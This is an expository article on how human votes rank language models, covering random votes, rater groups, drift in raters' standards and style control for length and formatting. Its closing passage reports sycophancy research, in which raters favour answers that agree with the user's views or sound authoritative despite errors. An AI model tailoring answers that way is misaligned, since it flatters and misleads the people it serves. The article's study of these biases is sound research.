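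Experts disagree on some questions too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the user but 0.40 on a quality labeled Endorse. With 60 replies, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts, two of them senior communications professors, each made 1,050 judgments. The paper concludes that their disagreements were reasonable, so no one should treat an expert's label as the correct answer.

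You can rarely tell from a single vote why someone cast it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a random vote on an open-ended question looks just like a sincere vote from someone with unusual taste. They suggest looking at all of a user's votes together, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. Platforms could also ask voters to write down their reasons, but many would probably leave instead.

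In 2024, Arena tested a way to detect suspicious users by comparing each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. The test included 25 ordinary users and 25 suspicious ones, whose prompts were meaningless or highly repetitive, such as "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, the method caught 13 of the 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The researchers found that the suspicious users it missed didn't always behave abnormally.

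### What random votes do to the scores

The effect of random votes is easy to calculate if they are spread evenly. Suppose X would beat Y in 60% of decisive votes, but 10% of votes are coin tosses. X's win rate becomes

0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 50% = 59%

On Arena's scale, X's lead shrinks from 70 points to 63. A model with a 90% win rate drops to 86%, and its lead shrinks from 382 points to 315. The testers also need about 23% more votes to detect any given difference, because every win rate moves a tenth of the way toward 50%.

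If raters prefer model X to model Y, X would still be expected to win even if half the votes were random. Random votes don't change the expected order of the models if every pair meets equally often and has the same share of random votes.

This protection disappears when some models receive a larger share of random votes than others. Suppose X wins 60% of its votes and Y wins 58% against the same group of opponents. If 30% of the votes on X are random and none of the votes on Y are, X's win rate drops to 57%, below Y's. On an open site, this could happen if a new model's release attracts visitors who vote without reading, or if careless voters were more common while an older model was available.

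Zhao and colleagues simulated careless voting spread evenly across about 55,000 public Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the recorded votes as correct, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random votes, and tracked the effect on three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
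| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

The paper's main claim, that a model can move by as many as five places when 10% of votes are poor, is correct. But the table doesn't show random votes moving models in a consistent direction. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks like chance.

A rough calculation supports this. An average model in this collection had about 1,700 votes, so the 10% simulation replaced about 170 of them. This would typically shift the model's win rate by half a percentage point by chance, or about four points on Arena's scale. Ordinary sampling error was about twice as large. A shift this small could move a model five places only if scores in the middle of the ranking were very close together. With more votes per model, the same share of random votes would cause less movement.

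The simulation also can't show how common careless voting is on Arena. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody has studied the motives of its typical visitor, so they couldn't estimate the true share of random votes. They separately simulated people deliberately voting for one model, which is a different problem because those votes all shift the results in the same direction.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

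Raters may differ in their judgments as groups as well as individually. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines whether a developer would get different results by hiring experts instead of ordinary crowdworkers. It uses MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers on a five-point scale.

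Jha found that the two experts rating each item disagreed on 50.1% of items, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within a group don't vary. Those items had no expert majority, so the result could depend on the rule for resolving disagreements. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all items, depending on the rule.

Jha avoids choosing a rule by limiting his main analysis to the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 items. He regards 9.2% as a minimum, because items on which raters agree are probably easier than the rest.

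Expertise may not explain why one verdict in eleven was reversed, because two groups of the same kind of people could produce this result. Suppose all four raters come from one population, each picks the more popular answer 82% of the time, and nobody calls a tie. The two pairs would name opposite winners by chance on about 9% of the items where both pairs were unanimous. Jha could test for this by shuffling the four raters on each item between the groups and counting the reversals again, but the paper reports no such test.

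Despite these reversals, the experts' and crowdworkers' votes put the six models in the same order. Jha found the same pattern on MT-Bench when he compared the benchmark's authors with the recruited experts. Among 246 items on which each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners on 8.5%, but the order of the six models was again the same.

Jha warns against being too reassured by this. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point, so the groups probably differed somewhat in which models they favored. The gaps between neighboring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most were small enough that a change of raters could affect the ranking.

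He then estimated how likely a change of raters would be to move at least one model on a larger leaderboard. The answer was 0.28 for six models, 0.86 for ten and 0.9997 for twenty. The calculation assumes that:

- each model's win rate shifts independently of the others, roughly following a normal distribution;
- the shifts stay as large as in MultiPref, so the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points;
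- the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates, so adding models narrows every gap.

Jha trusts the larger figures because this formula and resampling of the real votes both gave a 28% chance of a swap among six models. But the formula assumed equal gaps of 4.0 points, while the real gaps were uneven. By the same formula, the two closest models alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of any swap must be at least 38%. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 60% for the whole ranking, roughly twice the resampling figure.

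The 0.86 chance for ten models is therefore not well supported. If we shrink the shifts until the formula matches the resampling figure on the real gaps, the chance falls to about 0.25 for ten models but is still 0.98 for twenty. Jha's broader point holds, since almost any change of raters should move at least one model on a long, crowded leaderboard. But that move could be a swap between two models half a point apart, which would hardly matter to most users.

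### When averaging rescues a ranking

Averaging works well when raters' mistakes are independent. In the summary project, two raters agreed 72% of the time. If each independently picks the more popular summary with the same probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.72, which gives q = 0.83. The majority of three such raters would pick the more popular summary 92% of the time and agree with a fourth rater 78% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that taking the most common verdict of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, almost the predicted improvement.

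The calculation works whether the raters made independent mistakes or had independent tastes. A majority vote estimates what most raters of that kind would choose. It can't correct a mistake that most of them share, as in the earlier example of lay raters judging advice on drug doses. Three experts who check the facts would be more useful there.

Averaging over many prompts also doesn't correct the individual votes, which developers use to train reward models and run DPO. A wrong vote for X on one prompt and a wrong vote for Y on another may cancel in the ranking, but both remain in the training data. Jha suspects that reward models inherit differences between groups of raters, though he tested only language models used as judges, not reward models. All three judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

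For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from raters in the training groups and 69.6% from raters in the held-out group. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to new raters, but all the raters had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

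Whether a ranking holds under different raters depends on how large the gap between two models is compared with the change those raters would cause. GPT-4-Turbo led Llama-2-13B by enough that both hurried visitors and experts with a search engine preferred it. The two-point lead at the top of Arena's September 2026 text ranking amounts to only about 0.3 percentage points in win rate. A different group of raters could easily reverse the top two, even if it shifted the models' win rates by only a fifth as much as in MultiPref.

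## Whose preferences are counted, and how standards drift

Suppose 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers model A by 60 votes to 40, and the other 30% belong to a group that prefers model B by 80 to 20. A's share of all the votes is

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 48%

B therefore wins with 52%, although most raters belong to a group that favors A. This happens because the smaller group's votes are more lopsided. The result also depends on who is recruited, since A would win if the larger group made up more than 75% of the raters.

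A 60–40 split within a group can arise in two ways. In the first, 60% of its members always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. If each member of the other group also always prefers the same model, 52% of people prefer B, and B wins because it has majority support. In the second, every member of the larger group prefers A's answers on 60% of prompts. A then suits 70% of people better, but B still wins the vote. The vote totals are the same in both cases, so a tester can tell them apart only by collecting several votes from each person.

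### Three panels that record who votes

Arena's visitors are anonymous, but three other projects record who their raters are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings to detailed surveys about their backgrounds. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the voters on Showdown, the company's rival to Arena.

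| Project | Raters | Models | Rank changes between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | 21 | Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa; Llama 7B fell seven in Asia; PaLM 2 fell four in the US |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 people in the US and UK | 28 | Average shift of 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity |
| Showdown | Scale's contributors in over 100 countries | 13 at launch | Gemini joined the leaders in Africa, in Oceania and among people over 50 |

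Kirk and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, so their ranking is now out of date. Each participant was meant to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two related to their values, and two on an issue that divides their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Some of the regional changes in PRISM's model rankings are probably due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 random participants were very noisy. They aimed for at least 300 people each in the UK and the US, which left about 900 for the rest of the world. With 21 models and several regions, a few large changes in rank would appear even if everyone had the same taste.

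HUMAINE is larger but covers fewer countries. Participants chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns before voting. Petrova and colleagues recruited 22 overlapping groups, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led in both countries.

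Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average chat model had only 130 to 190 per group. A win rate based on one group's comparisons alone has a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. The statistical model reduces this error by also using data from the other groups. Sampling error still affects individual ranks, but the groups were of similar size, so it is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics.

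Showdown's voters use a free chat app that occasionally asks them to compare their current model's next answer with another model's. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the product manager, Gu, says voters are unpaid and see free access to expensive models as a perk. In her launch post, she calls the rankings representative, but 88.6% of the voters have a college degree, their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. If age matters as much as HUMAINE suggests, Showdown's overall ranking mostly reflects the preferences of young graduates.

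Gu reports that Claude and ChatGPT tied for first on every continent except Europe, where ChatGPT led alone, and that Gemini joined them in Africa and Oceania, the two continents with the fewest voters. Showdown lowers a model's rank only when a rival's confidence interval lies entirely above its own, so a group with few votes and wide intervals will have more models tied for first. In March 2026, Scale AI listed GPT-5.2 Chat first with about 8,500 votes. If 2.1% of those came from Oceania, in line with its share of voters, the model received about 180 votes there, which gives a margin of error of seven percentage points. Gemini's tie for first in Oceania could easily be due to the small number of votes.

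The same problem affects Gemini's tie for first among people over 50, who are also a small group on Showdown. HUMAINE independently found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people, which makes the Showdown result more believable.

### Different tastes or different questions

Groups with identical tastes can rank models differently if they ask different questions, because the choice of prompts affects which model wins. Kirk and colleagues give the example that men might rank GPT-4 lower if they asked more about aliens and GPT-4 answered those questions poorly.

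HUMAINE doesn't separate the two explanations. Its participants chose their own topics, most often health (12.9% of conversations), followed by sports (8.8%). Petrova and colleagues adjusted the scores for age, ethnicity and politics but not for topic, so part of the age difference may come from the questions each age group asked.

PRISM has better evidence that people's backgrounds have some effect on what they ask. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and estimated how each topic was related to gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion, after allowing for the type of conversation. About 11% of these relationships were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. Most of the relationships, though, were too weak to detect.

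To reduce the effect of these differences on the rankings, the researchers used a subset of participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation. They also found clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven nonreligious participants had asked. Participants still preferred different answers, so taste matters too, but there are too few such clusters to tell how much of a seven-place change it explains.

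*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports from more than 100,000 Showdown comparisons that people in different professions prefer different models. It also reports that lawyers use chat models heavily for drafting, while people in science and engineering mainly use them to solve problems. Their preferences may therefore differ because their tasks do, and a lawyer and an engineer might agree completely if they judged the same two contracts.

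The cleanest test would show members of every group the same prompts and answers, as researchers have done with experts and crowdworkers. A developer who wants to know whether older people value different qualities in an answer needs that test, but someone choosing a model for a retirement community doesn't, because the residents will ask their own questions as well as judge the answers by their own tastes.

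### How the sample changes the choice

Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone else. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from their US sample, selected the model that group had rated highest on average, and checked how the whole sample had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the whole sample liked less.

The researchers also drew panels of 100 people from a single group, such as men or white participants. The models chosen by all-male panels suited the population less well than those chosen by panels drawn from the full sample. The models chosen by all-white panels did slightly better than those chosen by representative panels on average across the whole population, but worse among people who weren't white.

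Testers can correct some imbalances after the vote through *post-stratification*, which weights each group's results by its share of the population. If a tester recruited equal numbers from the two groups in the opening example, A would win only 40% of the votes. Weighting the groups 70 to 30 would bring A back to 48%. Petrova and colleagues did this with census figures because their recruitment overrepresented small groups.

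The correction works only for traits the tester recorded. HUMAINE's weights don't include education or income, and they can't correct for differences between people who join Prolific and people of the same age and ethnicity who don't. Its model also adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't capture any preferences specific to young conservatives, for example.

Even a perfect sample may not produce a model that most people would choose. In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model was the favorite in 45% of the opening rounds it appeared in. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. That seems right, but 45% is a high share when people usually choose among four answers. If the other three were equally strong and choices followed the Bradley–Terry pattern, this model would beat each of them about 71% of the time in a direct comparison.

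### Giving a large minority a place near the top

Haghtalab and colleagues argue that a leaderboard should guarantee that every large group of users finds a model it likes near the top. They imagine six models, a to f, and a population in which 60% of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the votes on every pair, so a Bradley–Terry ranking is also alphabetical. Its top three are a, b and c, the three models that 40% of users like least.

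They then construct a second population of ten equal groups, each with its own order. Every pair again splits 60–40 in favor of the earlier letter, but each user's favorite is a, b or c, so the top three include everyone's favorite. Bradley–Terry scores can't distinguish the two populations because they depend only on the vote totals for each pair, not on which votes came from the same person.

The remedy is based on *local stability*, a property from research on electing committees. A list of the top k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. A whole ranking is locally stable if its top k models are locally stable for every k. In the first population, the top three models, a, b and c, are not locally stable, because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is above the limit of one third. The ranking a, b, f, c, d,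 e is locally stable.

Local stability doesn't determine which model should rank first. For a list of one model, the limit is 100%, so any model qualifies, and either A or B could be the winner in the opening example.

Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from Arena's 2025 data to test whether its method could fail in practice. They ranked the top 20 models separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then created users whose preferences varied randomly around one of those rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed. With more variation, only the top five failed. With a great deal of variation, every list passed because no large group agreed on an alternative.

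This simulation is weaker evidence than a study of real people would be. It treats "people who ask coding questions" and "people who ask for stories" as separate populations, but one person can do both. Some of the category rankings may also differ by chance, so some of the apparent disagreements may not be real. The result shows that the failure can arise from realistic rankings, but it doesn't show that Arena is neglecting 20% or 25% of its visitors.

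The proposed algorithm builds a list in rounds. It selects models that serve many users well, sets aside the users who are now satisfied, and chooses the next models for those who remain. To produce a ranking, it builds lists of one, two, four, eight and more models and joins them. The models that each new list adds are tied or in arbitrary order, so the ranking is less detailed. A second version, which adds one model at a time, did slightly better in the simulations but has no comparable proof.

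Both versions were stable at every length in the simulations, but the mathematical guarantee is much looser. For a list of k models, the proof for the first version allows a neglected group of up to roughly 64/k of users. This is no restriction for lists of 64 models or fewer, which includes any list most readers would look at.

The larger practical obstacle is the number of votes the algorithm needs from each person. The number of comparisons each sampled user must make grows roughly in proportion to k, multiplied by a factor for accuracy, so a stable top 20 would probably take at least dozens of votes per person. The average Arena user in the 2024 data cast far fewer, and about 60% of Showdown's voters have made three comparisons or fewer. The platform must also choose each pair based on the user's earlier votes, so it can't apply the method to votes it already has. A paid panel, where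 testers can ask each person for many comparisons, seems a more realistic place to try it.

Haghtalab and colleagues also assume that each user has one fixed order of preference, and they leave preferences that vary with the prompt to future work.

### The same models, judged more harshly

Raters' standards can change even if the mix of raters doesn't. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only votes between models that stayed the same throughout, either dated versions that companies present as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, or models with published weights. They excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models in different months.

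They then compared each pair of models only with itself at other times:

chance of a both-bad vote = baseline for the pair + monthly change × months since May 2023

Because each pair of models has its own baseline, better models can't create a trend by changing which pairs appear. Chen and colleagues found that the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, mid-2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

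The additional both-bad votes replaced decisive votes, while ties hardly changed. Voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model 66.5% of the time, with no trend. Given sampling error, that rate could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over those seven and a half months, while the both-bad share rose by about 14 points. The rate was less steady in 2023, falling by up to 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models.

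Chen and colleagues suggest that voters reject both answers when neither meets their standard, and otherwise pick the better one. That standard rises as people get used to better models. Choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a standard, so those choices can stay the same even as the standard rises.

They tested several other explanations:

- **Harder prompts.** The trend was 1.57 points a month after they allowed for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length. On easy, single-turn prompts in English, it was 1.30.
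- **Changes in how companies ran the models.** A "fixed" model can still get a new system prompt or a new length limit. The trend was 1.41 points among dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, and 1.16 among models whose answers stayed the same length.
- **Changes to the website.** Arena's battle page changed 56 times. Looking only at trends between changes reduced the estimate to 1.03 points, which was still clearly above zero.
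- **Different voters.** Among 24,508 voters who took part over at least a month, the both-bad share rose by 1.90 points a month when the researchers compared each voter with themselves. Newcomers also started out harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.
- **A strong model in the previous battle.** Voters who had just seen a stronger model weren't harsher in their next vote, so any change in standards probably built up gradually.

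Harder prompts are the most difficult of these to rule out. The voting log contains no text, so the researchers relied on labels a language model had assigned. They estimate that hidden differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to erase the trend. Under a less favorable assumption about how much prompts affect votes, the figure falls to about three times. The trend among frequently repeated prompts was similar, at 1.61 points, but its margin of error included zero.

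The evidence about individual voters is also indirect, because each "voter" is a network address, and the people using it may have changed. The both-bad share rose unevenly, jumping by about five points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and by nearly nine in August, when traffic surged in the last week of the data. Without that week, the trend is 1.56 points a month.

Together, the tests make it likely that voters became harder to please, but they don't show why. Voters may have raised their standards or started reading more closely. Better models may have caused the change, but their average strength rose so steadily that the researchers couldn't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed over time. The data ends in August 2024, before the release of almost every model now near the top of Arena, so the rate shouldn't be projected to 2026.

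### Comparing verdicts from different periods

The raw share of battles in which voters rated both answers bad does not reflect most of the progress in chat models. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the both-bad share across all battles was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

Fixed reference models can correct for drift in raters' standards. Suppose two unchanged models had a both-bad share of 15% in one test and 23% in another six months later, which means raters became harsher by eight points. If a developer's old model had a share of 12% in the first test, it would have had about 20% in the second. A new model with 17% in the second test is therefore about three points better than the old one, even though its raw share is five points higher.

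Chen and colleagues checked this method on 18 unchanged models with many votes. The both-bad share on each model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, enough to make 17 of the 18 appear to have clearly deteriorated. Subtracting the monthly change measured on pairs without that model reduced the average to 0.19 points. The correction works because the drift was similar for most models.

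Reference models still receive new prompts each month. Chen and colleagues suggest that a set of saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, since only the raters could change. They also recommend publishing the unadjusted figure, because a developer may need to know whether people are satisfied by today's standards.

The same caution applies to training data. If a developer combines "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from several years, equally good answers may have different labels. Labels that record which of two answers was better are less likely to have this problem.

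Relative choices are safer to compare over time, but rising standards can still affect scores based on them. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, each both-bad vote counts as half a win for each model. Suppose a model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes against a rival, while the decisive share of all votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it did in 2024. The model's lead shrinks from 82 points to 65, although voters who choose between the two favor it as strongly as before. To compare the size of a lead between years, a tester should therefore use only decisive votes.

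## How length, format and tone win votes

A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long, neatly organized and confident, but usually has to look things up to find out whether it is correct. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo paid crowdworkers 60p to check two answers for a list of errors, using Google or Wikipedia where necessary, and 30p to rate two answers for overall quality. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking a pair for errors and less than a minute and a half rating a pair for quality. The experts who checked Arena votes spent longer than either on each battle.

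First impressions also affect how raters judge the details. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less factual. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that raters decided early that an answer was bad and then expected to find errors. The same habit would help an answer that looks good.

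Researchers have measured how votes vary with length, headings, lists, bold text, confidence, cheerfulness, agreement with the user and citations. Arena adjusts its scores for length, headings, lists and bold text.

### How style control works

*Style control* estimates the scores that models would have if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Arena and Claude ranked lower than people's experience suggested.

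In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that model A beats model B (the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's) depend only on the two scores. Style control adds a term for each feature:

log-odds = (ln 10 / 400) × (sA − sB) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

Here sA and sB are the scores, and the four z's are the differences between the answers in length, headings, lists and bold text. Each coefficient g measures how much a difference in its feature changes the odds of winning. The software fits the scores and coefficients together by maximum likelihood.

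The software divides each difference by the two answers' combined total, (fA − fB)/(fA + fB), where f is the number of tokens, headings, lists or bold passages. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. The software then rescales these values so that each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

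Suppose raters cast 1,000 decisive votes on X, a wordy model, and Y, a terse one. X's answer is longer in 900 battles, and X wins 540 of them (60%). Y's answer is longer in the other 100, and X wins 45. X has 585 wins in total, which gives it a lead of 60 points. Now add a length term, simplified so that z is +1 when X's answer is longer and −1 when Y's is. If d is X's lead in log-odds, the fit has to satisfy

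d + g = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405

d − g = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201

The solution is d = 0.102 and g = 0.303. X's lead falls to 18 points, and style control attributes the other 42 to length. If both models' answers were equally long, X's expected share of the votes would be 52.6%.

This estimate depends heavily on the 100 battles in which Y wrote more. If X had won 35 of them instead of 45, X would be 19 points behind Y after the adjustment. Arena reduces this problem by estimating one set of coefficients from the votes on all its models, but it then has to assume that extra length has the same effect on votes for every pair of models and every kind of request.

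In 2024, LMSYS analyzed Arena votes and found coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two models with equal scores, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 points on Arena's scale. The same increase in any of the formatting features would add only three to five points. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

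The adjustment moved some models a long way. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. LMSYS also named Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its table lists that model in 6th place both before and after the adjustment. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place.

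Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Scale AI also uses it on Showdown. A 100-point lead in Arena's default view predicts a 64% win rate only when the two answers don't differ in style. A company that plans to use a model's answers unedited would learn more from the unadjusted scores, because its customers will see the length and formatting too.

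### The same features in 2026

*RSI Arena* provides newer estimates. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and people online and at COLM, a language-model conference, compared the assistants without seeing their names. Each agent then had three days to improve its assistant, using the votes on it, before a second round. Both rounds also included NVIDIA's instruction-tuned version of the model as a reference.

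In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes on answers of different lengths. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The longer answers may have won partly because they were better, since these percentages are not adjusted for quality. The table gives the style coefficients, with 95% intervals where available.

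| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Arena's 2024 coefficient for length falls within both of the newer intervals, so the table doesn't show that length has become more or less important. Lists had a larger effect in both rounds than in Arena's analysis. The coefficient for bold text was substantial in the first round and about zero in the second, perhaps because long answers often have both lists and bold text, and 795 votes are too few to separate their effects precisely. The comparison with Arena is rough, because one standard deviation can represent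 a bigger difference in one set of answers than in another.

In the first round, style control lowered NVIDIA's model from 1182 to 1094 and the best of the agents' assistants, trained by GPT-6 Astra, from 1161 to 1095. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote very short answers and gained 91 points from style control, but it still came last. The gap between the best and worst of the ten assistants shrank from 365 points to 208.

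NVIDIA's model and the Astra-trained assistant were about level again in the second round after adjustment for style, at 1054 and 1061. But in extra battles between them, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the Astra-trained assistant 18 times. Some of those battles used web search, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the scores. The two results are compatible because people can prefer one model's answers as written even if the formula attributes that preference to style.

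### When longer answers are better

The main objection to style control is that length and structure can make an answer better. A recipe is easier to follow in numbered steps than in a single paragraph. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may make it more accurate. The calculation uses only votes and counts of tokens and formatting, so it can't separate the appeal of length itself from the appeal of the useful content that came with it. Style control may therefore unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful content.

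The DeepSeek-trained assistant shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. Between rounds, its median answer grew from 61 tokens (a few sentences) to 508, and its gap to NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35 even after style control. The longer answers may have been better, since 61 tokens are too few for many requests, and the style-control formula would have been right to leave that improvement in the score. The formula may also have corrected too little for such a large change in length.

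Other assistants improved or kept their place without writing more. The one trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points relative to NVIDIA's model while its answers remained about the same length. The Astra-trained assistant stayed level with NVIDIA's model while its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305.

In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between human ratings of ten assistants and their progress on 12 benchmarks was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. If style control removed mostly bias, the correlation should have risen, because benchmarks don't depend on human votes. Ten models are too few to detect a small improvement, and benchmarks miss much of what people want from an answer. Still, this result gives no reason to treat the adjusted score as a purer measure of ability.

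A single length coefficient can also misrepresent how people respond to very long answers. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. A positive coefficient describes only the rise, so style control could keep lowering a rambling model's score to correct for an advantage its length no longer gave it.

A randomized trial would provide better evidence. Researchers could write a short and a long version of an answer, with the same facts in each. Each rater would compare one version, chosen at random, with a third answer that is the same for all raters. Any difference in votes beyond chance would then come from the length. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it wanted to run such trials.

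For now, comparing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings is more informative than choosing one. A model that leads in both probably isn't ahead because of length or formatting. If it leads only in the unadjusted ranking, a reader can read some of its answers and decide whether the extra material is useful.

### What style control leaves in the scores

Style control adjusts only for the features someone has chosen to count. It also doesn't correct the errors Bakshi and colleagues found in predicted win rates between related models, because it adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each style difference instead of multiplying the score gap.

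The recorded votes also stay the same, so a developer who trains a reward model on them will still teach it to favor long answers unless the developer corrects for length separately.

**Confidence.** Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They used hidden instructions to tell five models from 2023 to answer in different ways, such as authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

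| Instruction to the model | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers (2.2%), where the researchers found the most (24.6%). The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five kinds of instruction, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance. Part of it comes from how the study combined verdicts, since an error counted only if enough of the crowdworkers who saw the answer marked it. But the same rule applied to the cautious answers, where crowdworkers missed far fewer errors.

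Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that confidence raised the quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more confident. Answers written under an instruction to be cautious got the lowest ratings, probably partly because the instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

**Agreement with the user.** In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether people prefer answers that match their own views. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers had voted on and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula like the one used in style control, but with these features and without model scores.

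The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of votes it wasn't fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

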